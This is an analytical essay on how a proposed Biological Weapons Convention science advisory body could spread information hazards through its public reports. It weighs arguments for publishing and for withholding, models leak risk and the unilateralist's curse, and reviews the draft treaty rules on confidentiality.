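# Information hazards in public treaty reports on biological weapons threats

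## What a treaty science body would publish, and how publication could do harm

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the international treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. It has 189 member countries, called states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page on the treaty. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, or to help anyone else obtain them. They also promise one another the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. These two promises can conflict because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends.

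The treaty has fifteen articles and created few institutions. A conference reviews it every five years, but no standing group of scientists tells members what has changed in biology between reviews. The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed to this gap in a video message to negotiators in Geneva.

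Since 2023, those negotiators have been drafting a remedy, a science and technology body known as the Advisory Mechanism. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), any state party could put one expert on a Review Group, which would write a broad annual review of topics set by the states. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would turn that review into an annual report with findings and recommendations. Small temporary working groups could study single topics in depth, and before each five-yearly conference the Advisory Mechanism would prepare a wider study of what new science means for the treaty. The draft's list of subjects for advice starts with developments "that could pose a significant risk for purposes contrary to the Convention", followed by benefits, governance and education.

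None of this exists yet. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie's daily account of the talks, reports that delegations agreed in August 2026 that the Review Group would report to the states parties every year and that the five-yearly conference would receive a compilation. By the secretariat's count, they had agreed 93.5 per cent of the whole text, formally or informally. All of it is provisional, because no state is bound by any paragraph if the whole report fails, and the Working Group's mandate ends with a five-day session that opened on 7 December 2026.

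If the body is created, it will mainly publish regular, authoritative reports on which developments in biology someone could misuse. Governments need these reports to respond, but a person looking for a weapon could understand them just as easily.

### Information hazards

The usual term for this danger, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, a guide for researchers, makes a similar point about biosecurity, that spreading knowledge itself changes the threat, as spreading a dangerous material would.

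Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by the form in which information is shared, and three of these forms matter for a science report. A data hazard is specific detail that someone could use directly, such as a sequence, a blueprint or, to take a harmless example, the combination of a particular safe. An idea hazard is a general concept that carries risk even without the detail. For example, learning that safes of a certain make can be opened without the combination tells a competent locksmith that there is a method to find, even if nobody has described it.

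An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, so it involves no new information in the ordinary sense. Everyone in town can see the jeweller's back door, but if the police chief tells the newspaper that this is the door in town she worries about most, a burglar learns where to start.

Bostrom's explanation is that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding a good one. In a toy example where only one of a hundred candidate methods would work, a searcher who can identify it only by trying them one after another needs about fifty trials on average. A published list of three that includes the right one cuts the average to two. Real searchers have more to guide them, and a list is less useful to anyone who already has a good one, but when each trial takes months of laboratory work, even a modest narrowing saves a lot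 of time.

It follows, as Bostrom himself concluded, that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more an adversary can learn from their conclusions. The Advisory Mechanism would face this problem. An editor can remove a data hazard by deleting a line, but emphasis is much harder to remove because the Mechanism's purpose is to tell governments what to worry about.

Bostrom deliberately left open how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. A drafter can use his typology as a checklist, but a match with one of its categories is not, without further evidence, a reason to withhold information.

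### What makes a text a roadmap

A text is a roadmap if a reader can follow it towards a weapon. It can help that reader by singling out one goal from many, putting the steps in order, identifying the bottleneck (the step that has stopped others), or supplying a missing detail. Only supplying a missing detail requires anything like a protocol.

A hypothetical committee reports on a capability that takes five stages to achieve. The report contains no methods, and every fact in it has a public reference. The committee concludes that this capability is the most worrying of the dozen it considered. Four of the five stages have been routine for years. Earlier efforts failed at stage three, which a new class of tools has recently made much easier. A malicious reader of the report learns which capability to pursue, the order of its stages, roughly where to spend money, and which class of tools to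 look up.

The sentence about stage three is probably the worst of these, for a reason given in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). Many harmful projects need several pieces of information. Each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the hardest one to find is the most hazardous, because having it removes the most difficulty. That piece might be an experimental result, but Lewis and colleagues note that it could equally be an innovation with broad applications, or practical skill in some technique. The hazard also changes as the other pieces are found or the techniques get cheaper. A reviewer who checks only whether each sentence is already public can therefore approve every sentence of a report that, as a whole, is a roadmap for a harmful project.

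The imagined report is close to standard practice. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a framework for identifying and prioritising areas of concern in synthetic biology, the field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. The US National Academies built it after the Department of Defense and other agencies asked them, in 2016, to study the field's defence implications. One of the framework's merits is that it "facilitates the identification of bottlenecks and barriers". But a published list of priorities could also help an attacker choose a goal, and the attacker would face the same bottlenecks that the framework identifies.

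A government deciding where to place a control wants to know which step is hard, because a control on an easy step achieves little. The parts of a report that are most useful for policy therefore overlap heavily with the parts that would guide an attacker, and deleting the technical detail leaves most of that overlap in place. A treaty body can still limit the hazard through how it describes a weakness. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises taking as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard when raising a concern, since showing in practice that a weakness leads to a threat adds to the hazard of having suggested it. A report can likewise note that a weakness exists in principle without establishing that exploiting it would work.

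### Tacit knowledge and uplift

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, take the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". They distinguish three varieties. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has bothered or wanted to do so. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of the hands and senses that a person gains through practice. Collective tacit knowledge develops when specialists from different disciplines work together over time, and no single member of the team has all of it.

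Their evidence comes partly from student teams in iGEM, an annual competition in engineering biology. One student planned to combine computer modelling with laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics. An ethnographer who followed two other teams recorded long cycles of failed experiments and standard parts that did not work reliably. These students were supervised at universities and could ask senior staff for help. Jefferson and colleagues argue that people outside such institutions, including terrorists, find this kind of skill much harder to acquire.

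They also quote the opposing view of the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, who wrote in 2009 that a principal part of synthetic biology's agenda is an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" in bioengineering. Revill and Jefferson took a middle position and found that information technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. All of this work predates today's AI models. Weak tacit knowledge seems the most exposed, since it can be passed on in writing, whereas readers can't get manual skill or a working team from a document. An offhand remark in a treaty report about why an experiment tends to fail, and what experienced people do about it, may therefore be more hazardous than a page of textbook biology.

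Uplift from a source of help is a person's chance of succeeding at a task with that help, minus their chance without it. A report that repeats what its reader could find in an afternoon gives almost no uplift, however alarming its tone. The same report can give a great deal of uplift to one reader and none to another. Lewis and colleagues apply much the same test, labeling information high risk only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available.

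A report that gives no uplift could still do harm. For any one class of reader, the expected harm is roughly the number of such people, times the chance that any given one tries, times the chance that the attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does. Uplift concerns ability, so it mainly affects the chance of success. An attention hazard can raise the chance that someone tries at all, or lead someone who would have tried anyway to attempt something worse.

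### Who might misuse a report

A state weapons programme has laboratories, staff and time. Lewis and colleagues reason that actors this capable probably already know the easily discovered hazards, or will find them unaided, so the technical content of a public report offers them little. A state could still learn which capabilities other countries' experts consider feasible, and which of their own countries' defences those experts think are weak.

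Organised groups have some money and some recruits, but their attempts at biological weapons have mostly failed. Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011), in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, note that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to produce and disperse biological weapons in the 1990s, while a much cruder attack by another cult, in the United States in 1984, made about 751 people ill. In their account, materials and published methods were not enough without skill, organisation and some luck. A report could help a group like this more than it would help a state, because the group might otherwise pick an unpromising project or spend its money on the wrong step.

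The risk from lone individuals depends heavily on their training and access. An untrained person who reads that a capability is worrying still cannot build it, but a trained scientist already has the tacit knowledge and the access, and might need only the idea. Suk and colleagues cite the belief that a single actor was behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Lewis and colleagues argue that publicising even an easily rediscovered insight can be risky when many unsophisticated people might misuse it, because many of them would not have come up with it themselves.

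Suk and colleagues reviewed 27 assessments of bioterrorism published between 1997 and 2008 and concluded that debate focuses too much on sophisticated research and too little on how unlikely terrorists are to reproduce it. This is reassuring for a body that watches the scientific frontier, because it will mostly write about sophisticated work. But their ranking of cases rests on scores from an expert workshop and is fifteen years old. Their review also left out state programmes, the only class of misuser capable of advanced work.

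### Closed meetings, restricted papers and public reports

Deciding how "open" such a body should be involves at least three choices. The experts can deliberate in public or in private. Their papers can go to a restricted list of readers, such as governments, or to nobody outside the room. The body can also publish its findings, in full or in part. The October 2025 draft treats each choice separately, with closed sessions, distribution to national contact points among others, and findings that "may be posted online".

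A science body can meet in private and still publish reports, as a trial run showed. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, simulated the proposed body in an online meeting in November 2023 and a smaller one in Trieste in February 2024. *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) says both meetings were by invitation only and under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The organisers published reports of both meetings. They also recommended "robust protocols that balance transparency and confidentiality", but did not specify what those would contain.

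Closing the meeting lets experts speak frankly and keeps tentative concerns from circulating, but it has no effect on a hazard that ends up in the published text. Restricting circulation of the text does address that hazard, but in a treaty with 189 members, even a restricted list of recipients is long and may well include a state with a covert programme. Restriction is therefore a better defence against groups and individuals than against states. It also makes the science body less visible, and the International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) lists visibility among the key considerations in designing the body.

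### AI as a subject and as a reader

AI is one subject for the body to report on. The InterAcademy Partnership chose the intersection of AI and the life sciences as the topic of its trial. At the opening of the August 2026 session, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the chair of the negotiations, mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them. In December, Guterres made the stronger claim that these tools are making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before" (*AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Hürriyet Daily News). Experiments are needed to establish how much AI models actually help a would-be attacker.

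AI also changes who can use a public text. In 2018, Lewis and colleagues listed several mild protections that stop short of secrecy: not pointing out a possible misuse, writing in jargon that only professionals follow, and relying on the fact that papers seldom record practical know-how. They doubted that these would still work if the scientific literature became more accessible. AI models make it more accessible by explaining jargon on request and combining findings from dozens of papers into one answer, so information that was safe because it was scattered is now less safe.

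If anyone can have a model put public facts in order, a treaty report that does the same adds less uplift than it would have ten years ago. But a model asked for dangerous possibilities may produce a long list with little to separate the serious from the fanciful, so the judgement of 25 experts about which ones are serious would still add uplift. Once that judgement is online, someone could benefit from it without having heard of the BWC, because a model can retrieve the report and pass on its emphasis in answer to a vague question.

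## Theoretical arguments for publishing and for withholding

A treaty body's report can help a malicious reader even if it contains no protocol. That alone doesn't justify withholding it, because withholding can also lead to deaths. Lewis and colleagues argue that openness and secrecy can both backfire, and that the right choice depends on who might use the information as well as on its content. They reject the usual picture of a scale running from openness to secrecy.

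### The case for restraint

A body can publish a withheld finding later, but nobody can take a finding back once it is online. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt 2018) made this point after a team published its laboratory construction of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Specialists already knew that such work was feasible, but Esvelt argued that most people would not have connected it with more dangerous viruses, and that news articles then spelled out the possibilities for them. A single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a hazard of this kind.

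Esvelt also worried about repeated citation of hazardous information that is already public. Each citation seems nearly harmless, but together they make dangerous details easy for anyone to find, so he left the references out of one paragraph. A treaty body that reviews the literature every year would produce many such citations.

Attackers and defenders may also gain unequally from the same text. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which is mainly about whether to publish AI research, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare several fields by what defenders can do with a disclosure. Disclosing a software flaw tends to favour defence, because the company can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. But some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and where no good defence exists, publication helps defenders little. Shevlane and Dafoe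 add that the attackers who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. In biology that probably means trained individuals and well-funded groups, more than states or amateurs.

An authoritative source adds to the hazard by helping readers judge which claims are credible. Lewis and colleagues note that a public dispute over whether to release a finding shows bad actors which approaches experts consider dangerous. An official report could have the same effect without a dispute. Someone who doubts a single laboratory's result may trust it once an expert committee endorses it.

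Supporters of openness can reply that the same committee could also use its credibility to convince people that a much-discussed danger is unrealistic. This might discourage some would-be attackers, but it would also save others from wasting time on an unworkable approach.

Advocates of publishing also argue that withholding information achieves little if someone else is about to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility when deciding and ask which rule they would want their whole field to follow. If every publisher assumes that others will publish anyway, nobody will withhold anything.

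### The case for openness

People can't defend against a danger they don't know about, and some who do know will not act without public pressure. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) modelled a government and a terrorist group both searching for vulnerabilities, the government to fix them and the group to attack them. Shared information speeds up both searches. They found that releasing information is often the better strategy when the government can draw on the skills of the wider society more effectively than the terrorists can use what it releases.

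Shapiro and Siegel discuss a study of weaknesses in a food supply chain. The researchers briefed US officials and the industry months before publication, but health officials still tried to block the article. Shapiro and Siegel point out that this objection made sense only if the industry had not fixed the weaknesses in the meantime. A company that would pay for its own repairs after an attack, but not for most of the public's losses, will spend too little on protection, and publicity can lead it to spend more. Publicity might also push governments that delay paying for biological defences, while a confidential report would put much less pressure on them.

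Openness also lets outside scientists catch errors. In 2013 researchers described what they believed was a new type of toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had an antidote. Lewis and colleagues explain that this severely limited how many groups could work on an antidote. When other laboratories later received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. A closed committee could hold a similar mistaken belief for years. But sharing the strains with selected laboratories was enough to expose this error, so the case supports wider access more clearly than it supports publication to everyone.

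How much a treaty body can learn from outsiders by publishing depends on the subject. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) examines when disclosure makes a system safer. In Shevlane and Dafoe's summary of Swire's work, open-source software benefits because outsiders help repair it, while an army has little to learn by publishing the location of its land mines. A treaty report could contain both kinds of material. Outsiders might well correct a judgement that some technique is dangerous, but they would have less to add to a list of countries with weak laboratory controls.

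Secrecy also makes other states suspicious. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, written three years after the 2001 anthrax letters, criticised secret American studies of biological threats. Defensive and offensive research differ mainly in intent, which outsiders can't observe, so rival states react to what a programme could do. They may start similar work, and defensive work may gradually become offensive. NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* similarly argues that transparency can reduce misperceptions and discourage arms racing.

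Tucker's argument is weaker for a treaty body, which would have no laboratories. Suspicion would instead be about its membership and about which governments had seen the confidential version of a report. Tucker thought openness should be the default, but he also wanted governments to omit sensitive technical details from their declarations. Few people on either side want a treaty report to include protocols. The two sides disagree mostly about how much a report should say about priorities and weak points.

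Finally, many countries have no intelligence service capable of assessing biological threats and depend on what others publish. The BWC Working Group's mandate was for a mechanism to advise the states parties as a whole, including these countries. Supporters of restraint can reply that circulating reports confidentially to governments would meet this need. Confidential reports would reach foreign ministries, but perhaps not the hospitals and university laboratories that would have to act on the advice.

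Advocates of withholding have a stronger reply to the claim that publication raises the alarm. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects this claim as a justification for risky experiments, because it would allow scientists to create a new pandemic risk to show that one exists. This objection applies less to a report that only describes existing work. Still, Shevlane and Dafoe observe that raising the alarm is redundant if there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, and valuable if it identifies one of many hidden weaknesses. That kind of alarm also helps attackers most when they have many options to search through.

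### A simple model of expected harm

Much of this disagreement is about how much a publication adds to what a misuser would have learned anyway. A simple model makes this explicit:

expected harm = (1 − a) × p × L

Here a is the chance that a misuser would learn the point anyway, p is the added chance of an attack if the misuser would not otherwise have learned it, and L is the number of deaths an attack would cause. The term p combines the number of potential misusers with their chances of trying and succeeding.

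The numbers in this example are invented. If p is one in a million and L is a million deaths, p × L is one expected death. Publication then adds 0.05 expected deaths if a is 0.95, and 0.5 if a is 0.5. If publication would also save 0.2 lives on average by prompting better defences, the committee should publish in the first case and withhold in the second. The two options are equal when a is 0.8. Two experts who disagree only about how easily an attacker would find the point can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

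The values of these terms are not well known. For example, a depends on which misuser the committee has in mind and on what counts as "the point". For a trained biologist, a might be 0.95 for a fact in a well-read journal, but much lower for the judgement that this fact is the most worrying of the year's findings. The report would publish both, so a committee that looks up each fact in the public literature will tend to overestimate a.

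There is little evidence for estimating p. Biological attacks are rare, so there are few past cases to count. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers risk breaking national security laws or the weapons treaties themselves if they test whether AI helps people develop weapons, so they often measure help with harmless tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of the other relevant data. Anyone using the test results to estimate p then has to guess how well the harmless tasks represent the dangerous ones.

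The loss L varies enormously between hazards. Lewis and colleagues regard the worst case for the toxin as a new weapon of terror, while the worst case for some work on contagious viruses threatens human civilisation. The benefit of publication is just as uncertain, and estimating it also requires a factor like a, because defenders might have learned the same information some other way.

Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has larger consequences than overestimating it. Suppose that p in the model is equally likely to be one in ten million, one in a million or one in 100,000. The middle value is one in a million, but the average is 3.7 in a million, because the highest value accounts for most of it. At an a of 0.95, using the average raises the expected harm from 0.05 deaths to about 0.19, almost as large as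 the benefit of 0.2. The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If there is a small chance that a report prompts a defence that stops a pandemic, the average benefit is also well above the middle estimate. Uncertainty therefore favours caution only if the possible harms have a longer tail than the possible benefits. That seems plausible for a finding with no available defence, and much less so for one with a cheap fix.

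### How likely a restricted document is to leak

A committee that decides against publication may still want to share a finding with governments, or at least among its own members. If each of n recipients has a chance r of leaking it, and these chances are independent, then all of them keep the secret with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − r)^n

The number of recipients could vary a lot, depending on whether a document stays with the Reporting Committee or goes to every state party. If each recipient independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 7 per cent for a working group of 15, 12 per cent for a committee of 25 and 61 per cent for some 190 states. Nobody knows the real figure, so other values are worth trying.

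| Recipients | r = 0.1% | r = 0.5% | r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5% | 7% | 26% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 12% | 40% |
| 190 | 17% | 61% | 98% |

The independence assumption is probably wrong. If every recipient reads the document on the same server, one break-in exposes all the copies. Leaks then tend to happen together, and for a given r the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case where everyone leaks or nobody does, that chance is 0.5 per cent, however long the list.

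Other errors make the formula too optimistic. Each state amounts to several recipients, because its delegation will pass the document to colleagues. If five officials in each of 190 states read it, each with an r of 0.5 per cent, the chance of a leak is about 99 per cent. If that 0.5 per cent is the chance per year, a group of 15 has about a 53 per cent chance of at least one leak over ten years. People may also take less care with a document that hundreds of others have seen, which would make r rise with n.

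Tucker thought that trusted insiders posed a greater risk than outside thieves, and that background checks could reduce this risk but not eliminate it. He was writing about laboratories, where the risk included theft of pathogens, but his point also applies to reports with restricted circulation, because everyone on the distribution list is an insider. A small committee has a reasonable chance of keeping a secret for a while, but anything sent to every state party should be written as if the public will eventually read it.

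### The unilateralist's curse

Too much disclosure can result from good intentions as well as from carelessness or malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can act alone, for example by publishing a finding. Each member estimates the value of publication to the common good, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If publication would do more harm than good, most members may judge this correctly, but the finding still comes out if even one member mistakenly arrives at a positive estimate. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

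The formula is the same as for leaks, except that r becomes the chance that one member wrongly judges publication to be beneficial. In one of their examples, the true value of the action is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each member has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50 per cent in a group of four and about 99 per cent in a group of 25. A larger group's average estimate tends to be more accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group.

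Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the horsepox work was a real case of one scientist in 100 pursuing research that should have been left alone.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members can pool their reasoning, although with a hazardous finding this may involve the disclosure in dispute. Each member can also require a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two members and 1 for four. Members can also defer to the group, for instance through a majority vote, which in effect uses the middle estimate. In Bostrom and colleagues' simulations, a vote did almost as well as perfect knowledge.

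If each expert in a treaty body can publish alone, the most optimistic estimate decides, and the body would tend to publish too much. The bias reverses if publication requires unanimity, because the most pessimistic member can then block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example of this reversed bias. A majority vote avoids both problems if the members' errors are at least partly independent, but it works only if the losing side abides by the result.

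In one of the two main objections to the unilateralist's curse, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational agents would avoid it, so it is not a flaw in collective action as such. Such an agent would notice that her decision matters only if everyone else has decided against publishing, and would treat this as evidence that she is wrong to publish. Bostrom and colleagues also make this point, but doubt that real people can do the calculation.

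*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to the historical record, in which dissidents acting alone have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this record does not clearly support their side, though they suggest that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgement of most colleagues with access to them. Ellsberg exposed what a government had concealed about its own conduct, as would an expert who revealed a state's secret weapons programme. The comparison does not extend to an expert who revealed how to get past a technical bottleneck.

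### When harmless facts add up

Facts that are harmless individually can be harmful when combined, which is known as the aggregation problem. Votes and thresholds can miss this danger because they apply to one finding at a time. Shapiro and Siegel describe a doctoral student who used public information to map the fibre-optic network of the United States and find its critical choke points. Bostrom and colleagues recall that staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, then one of the world's best-kept scientific secrets.

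Suppose that a project needs five pieces of information and that someone planning misuse has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one unaided. The chance of finding all five is about 3 per cent. If a report supplies one piece, the chance rises to about 6 per cent. If earlier publications have already supplied the other four, the same piece raises the chance from 50 to 100 per cent. A reviewer therefore can't judge the hazard of publishing a piece of information without knowing what else is available. For a body that reports every year, this includes its own earlier reports.

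Defenders also need combined information. The student's map also pointed to cost-effective ways to make the network more resilient, which nobody could have seen from the separate facts. Much of a treaty report's value would likewise come from combining findings that are otherwise scattered among specialists in different fields.

The aggregation argument is also hard to limit, because almost any fact could become hazardous when combined with others. Shapiro and Siegel counted more than a hundred categories of "sensitive but unclassified" information in the US government. They surveyed 186 homeland security officials, of whom 67 per cent said the use of such labels had increased since 2000 and only five people said it had decreased. *Protecting Sensitive Information* favours voluntary restraint over formal limits on speech, including for risk assessments that identify weaknesses and analyses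 of hypothetical new attacks. A treaty body would write both kinds of document, and would need to check each draft against its previous reports and the scientific literature.

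## What the treaty and the draft rules say about openness

A treaty body can withhold a passage only if its rules let someone decide to do so and its member states accept the decision. Two articles of the Biological Weapons Convention are relevant: Article X, on sharing science, and Article XII, on reviewing it. The October 2025 draft rules of the Advisory Mechanism add provisions on who may attend its meetings and where its findings go. Neither the treaty nor the draft has a procedure for handling a passage that could help someone build a weapon.

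### Articles X and XII

Under Article X, states parties promise the "fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes and have a right to take part in it. Those able to do so must also cooperate in applying biological discoveries to disease prevention and other peaceful ends. States must carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

These duties leave more discretion than the phrase "fullest possible" suggests. They cover information for peaceful use, so a detail that is useful only in a weapon falls outside them. Few hazardous findings fit that description, because the same result often helps vaccine developers, and Article X has no test for deciding which use should count. The exchange is also between states parties, and the wording does not require them to make anything public, so a report sent to every member government but kept off the internet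 seems compatible with Article X.

A report shared with only some governments would be harder to defend. The BWC Working Group recalls in its draft that several review conferences have urged countries with advanced biotechnology to promote technology transfer "on an equal and non-discriminatory basis". Review conferences have also warned states not to use Article III, which bans passing on biological weapons or helping others to make them, as a reason to restrict transfers for permitted purposes. But they have also called for effective national export controls, so that a transfer goes ahead only when its intended use is permitted. Under these statements, states may restrict a transfer because of what the recipient plans to do, but should not restrict it because of the recipient's country.

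That distinction works much better for goods than for publications. An official who licenses the export of a fermenter can ask the buyer what it is for, and refuse if the answer is unconvincing. A committee that posts a report online can't ask its readers how they will use it. It could ask governments if it sent the report only to them, but every state party would answer that its purposes are peaceful, because the treaty forbids any others.

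Members of a universal treaty also expect equal access because they have accepted equal obligations. A country with no biotechnology industry gave up the same weapons as a country with a large one, and Article X is much of what it got in return. The International Science Council wants the new body to serve all states parties "regardless of their national science, technology and innovation resources". Withholding a page from every member most disadvantages countries without their own weapons analysts, even though it formally treats all members equally.

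Disputes over access are much older than the Advisory Mechanism. CBW Events describes a decades-long disagreement between importing countries, some of which want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, and exporting countries, which want to keep sovereign control over licensing. In August 2026 delegations agreed on a paragraph recalling earlier understandings about restrictions on transfers, including transfers of scientific knowledge. They then disagreed over a line asking states to keep their transfer rules consistent with the Convention, "including inter alia Article 10". According to the United Nations transcript of the 21 August plenary, the United States objected that naming this article without Articles III or VII would unbalance the text. France, Germany and Japan also opposed the reference, while Iran, Cuba and Belarus defended it.

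A rule that let a committee withhold scientific information would probably run into the same argument. Countries that already resent being refused export licences could see it as another refusal, and they might suspect that most of the experts making the decision came from exporting countries.

Article XII is even less specific about publication. When states review together how the treaty is working, they must take into account relevant new scientific and technological developments, but they don't have to tell the public about them. They could meet the requirement by reading a public report, hearing a confidential briefing or submitting their own papers. Until now, according to the International Science Council, they have relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations.

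### Closed meetings and optional publication

Under paragraph 4 of the draft terms of reference, the Advisory Mechanism's findings and recommendations "may be posted online". The treaty's secretariat, a small office called the Implementation Support Unit, may also distribute them "as appropriate", including to national contact points. The word "may" allows material to be withheld, but the paragraph doesn't specify who decides or on what grounds. It also covers only findings and recommendations, not the background papers and supporting evidence, where technical details are most likely to appear.

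The Mechanism's reports would probably be published by default. They would go to the annual Meeting of States Parties, and official documents of BWC meetings are normally posted online. The Working Group's draft, for instance, states that all the documents it lists are available on the BWC website and in the UN's public document system. To restrict a report, a committee would have to send it by another route, and the draft doesn't provide one.

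Rule 8, headed "Confidentiality", is a single sentence that closes the Mechanism's deliberations to outsiders. It doesn't cover notes, drafts or finished documents.

Rule 3 sets out exceptions for observers, who generally need the chairperson's prior written approval, but a state party with no expert taking part in the Review Group can send an observer by notifying the chairperson at least seven days ahead. All 189 states parties can therefore have someone at Review Group meetings. The Reporting Committee looks more private, because non-members can apparently attend only with the chairperson's approval. A temporary working group would be smaller still, with at most 15 members, but its chairperson could invite further specialists from universities and industry. The draft's code of conduct applies to members, so these guests would apparently have no duties under it.

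Rule 7.3(d) is the only rule in that code aimed directly at the misuse of what members learn. It bars them from using knowledge gained from their participation "for purposes contrary to the Convention", but does not restrict disclosure itself. An expert who explained a technical bottleneck to a weapons programme would break the rule, but one who explained it to a journalist, sincerely believing that the public needed to know, probably would not, even though the unilateralist's curse describes this second situation. The heaviest penalty available, under rule 9, is dismissal from the Mechanism. Dismissal might deter someone who values the appointment, but it cannot protect information that has already been disclosed.

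Paragraph 29 comes closer to a duty of silence. It would have experts give "assurances of confidentiality, as appropriate", and declare any conflicts of interest. But it belongs to a section on independence, which is meant to keep political influence out of the advice. A promise made for that purpose would naturally cover who argued for what, but might not cover a technical fact mentioned in the discussion. The draft doesn't provide wording for the promise or specify how long it lasts.

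The last relevant provision would have both standing bodies adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". Consensus alone would favour caution, since it gives every expert a veto, but the provision for minority views favours openness. If 24 members of the Reporting Committee wanted to leave a bottleneck out of a report and one member thought governments must hear about it, that member could ask to have the point recorded as a minority view. The others would have no clear way to refuse, short of blocking the whole report.

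Printing both sides would also reveal the dispute, which can add to the hazard. On most subjects, though, recording minority views is a good safeguard because it makes it harder for a majority, or for governments pressuring their nominees, to suppress an inconvenient finding. An exception for hazardous detail would need to be narrow enough to preserve this safeguard.

### What the draft leaves out

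The October draft has no procedure for grading a passage by its sensitivity, redacting it or withholding it, and no definition of sensitive information. It also leaves open who would judge a doubtful passage, and all the candidates have drawbacks.

The chairperson could decide quickly, but many states might contest a judgement made by one person. A decision by the states parties would be more legitimate, but they would have to read the passage first, which would mean showing it to up to 189 governments. The secretariat would see every document anyway, but under the draft it would have seven staff, who would also have to support the treaty's other work. The Reporting Committee would probably be the best choice, because it has the expertise and is small enough to keep a secret for a while. But it works by consensus, so the draft would need a rule for whether a passage is printed or left out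 while members disagree about it.

Both bodies would also have little time to meet. The draft budget covers four days of meetings a year for the Review Group and six for the Reporting Committee. In its six days, the Committee's members, up to 25 people, would have to discuss the Review Group's findings and agree on a report with recommendations. Checking whether harmless facts become dangerous when combined should happen between meetings, but the draft doesn't assign that work to anyone.

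Even with a good procedure for the Mechanism's own reports, hazardous information could still be published in states' working papers. The draft encourages states to scan for emerging technologies that someone could misuse, and to share their reflections on risks through these papers. Delegations write the papers themselves, and under the draft nobody would check them for hazardous content before they became official documents. A national submission could therefore include a passage that the Reporting Committee had deliberately left out of a report.

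### Declarations and the abandoned protocol

States parties to the treaty are already supposed to exchange annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as their high-containment laboratories, their biological defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. Some states publish theirs, and others restrict them to fellow states parties. The October draft would offer states more help preparing these declarations, but it wouldn't change who may read them.

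Restricting a declaration is simple because each government describes its own facilities and decides who may see the description. No government owns a report by 25 experts serving in a personal capacity. If every state could restrict the passages that touched on its laboratories or industry, the public version would lose a lot of material that was merely embarrassing, while a hazardous passage that concerned no particular state would stay in. The declarations show that the secretariat can run a channel for states only, and a restricted annex could in principle use the same one. However, the annex would then have so many readers that the chance of a leak would be high.

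In the 1990s negotiators worked on a much fuller set of secrecy rules as part of a legally binding protocol for checking that states were complying with the treaty. The draft included a confidentiality annex to protect commercial and security secrets, because checks can expose a vaccine manufacturer's production methods to competitors or the weak points of a country's biological defences to its rivals. The talks halted in 2001.

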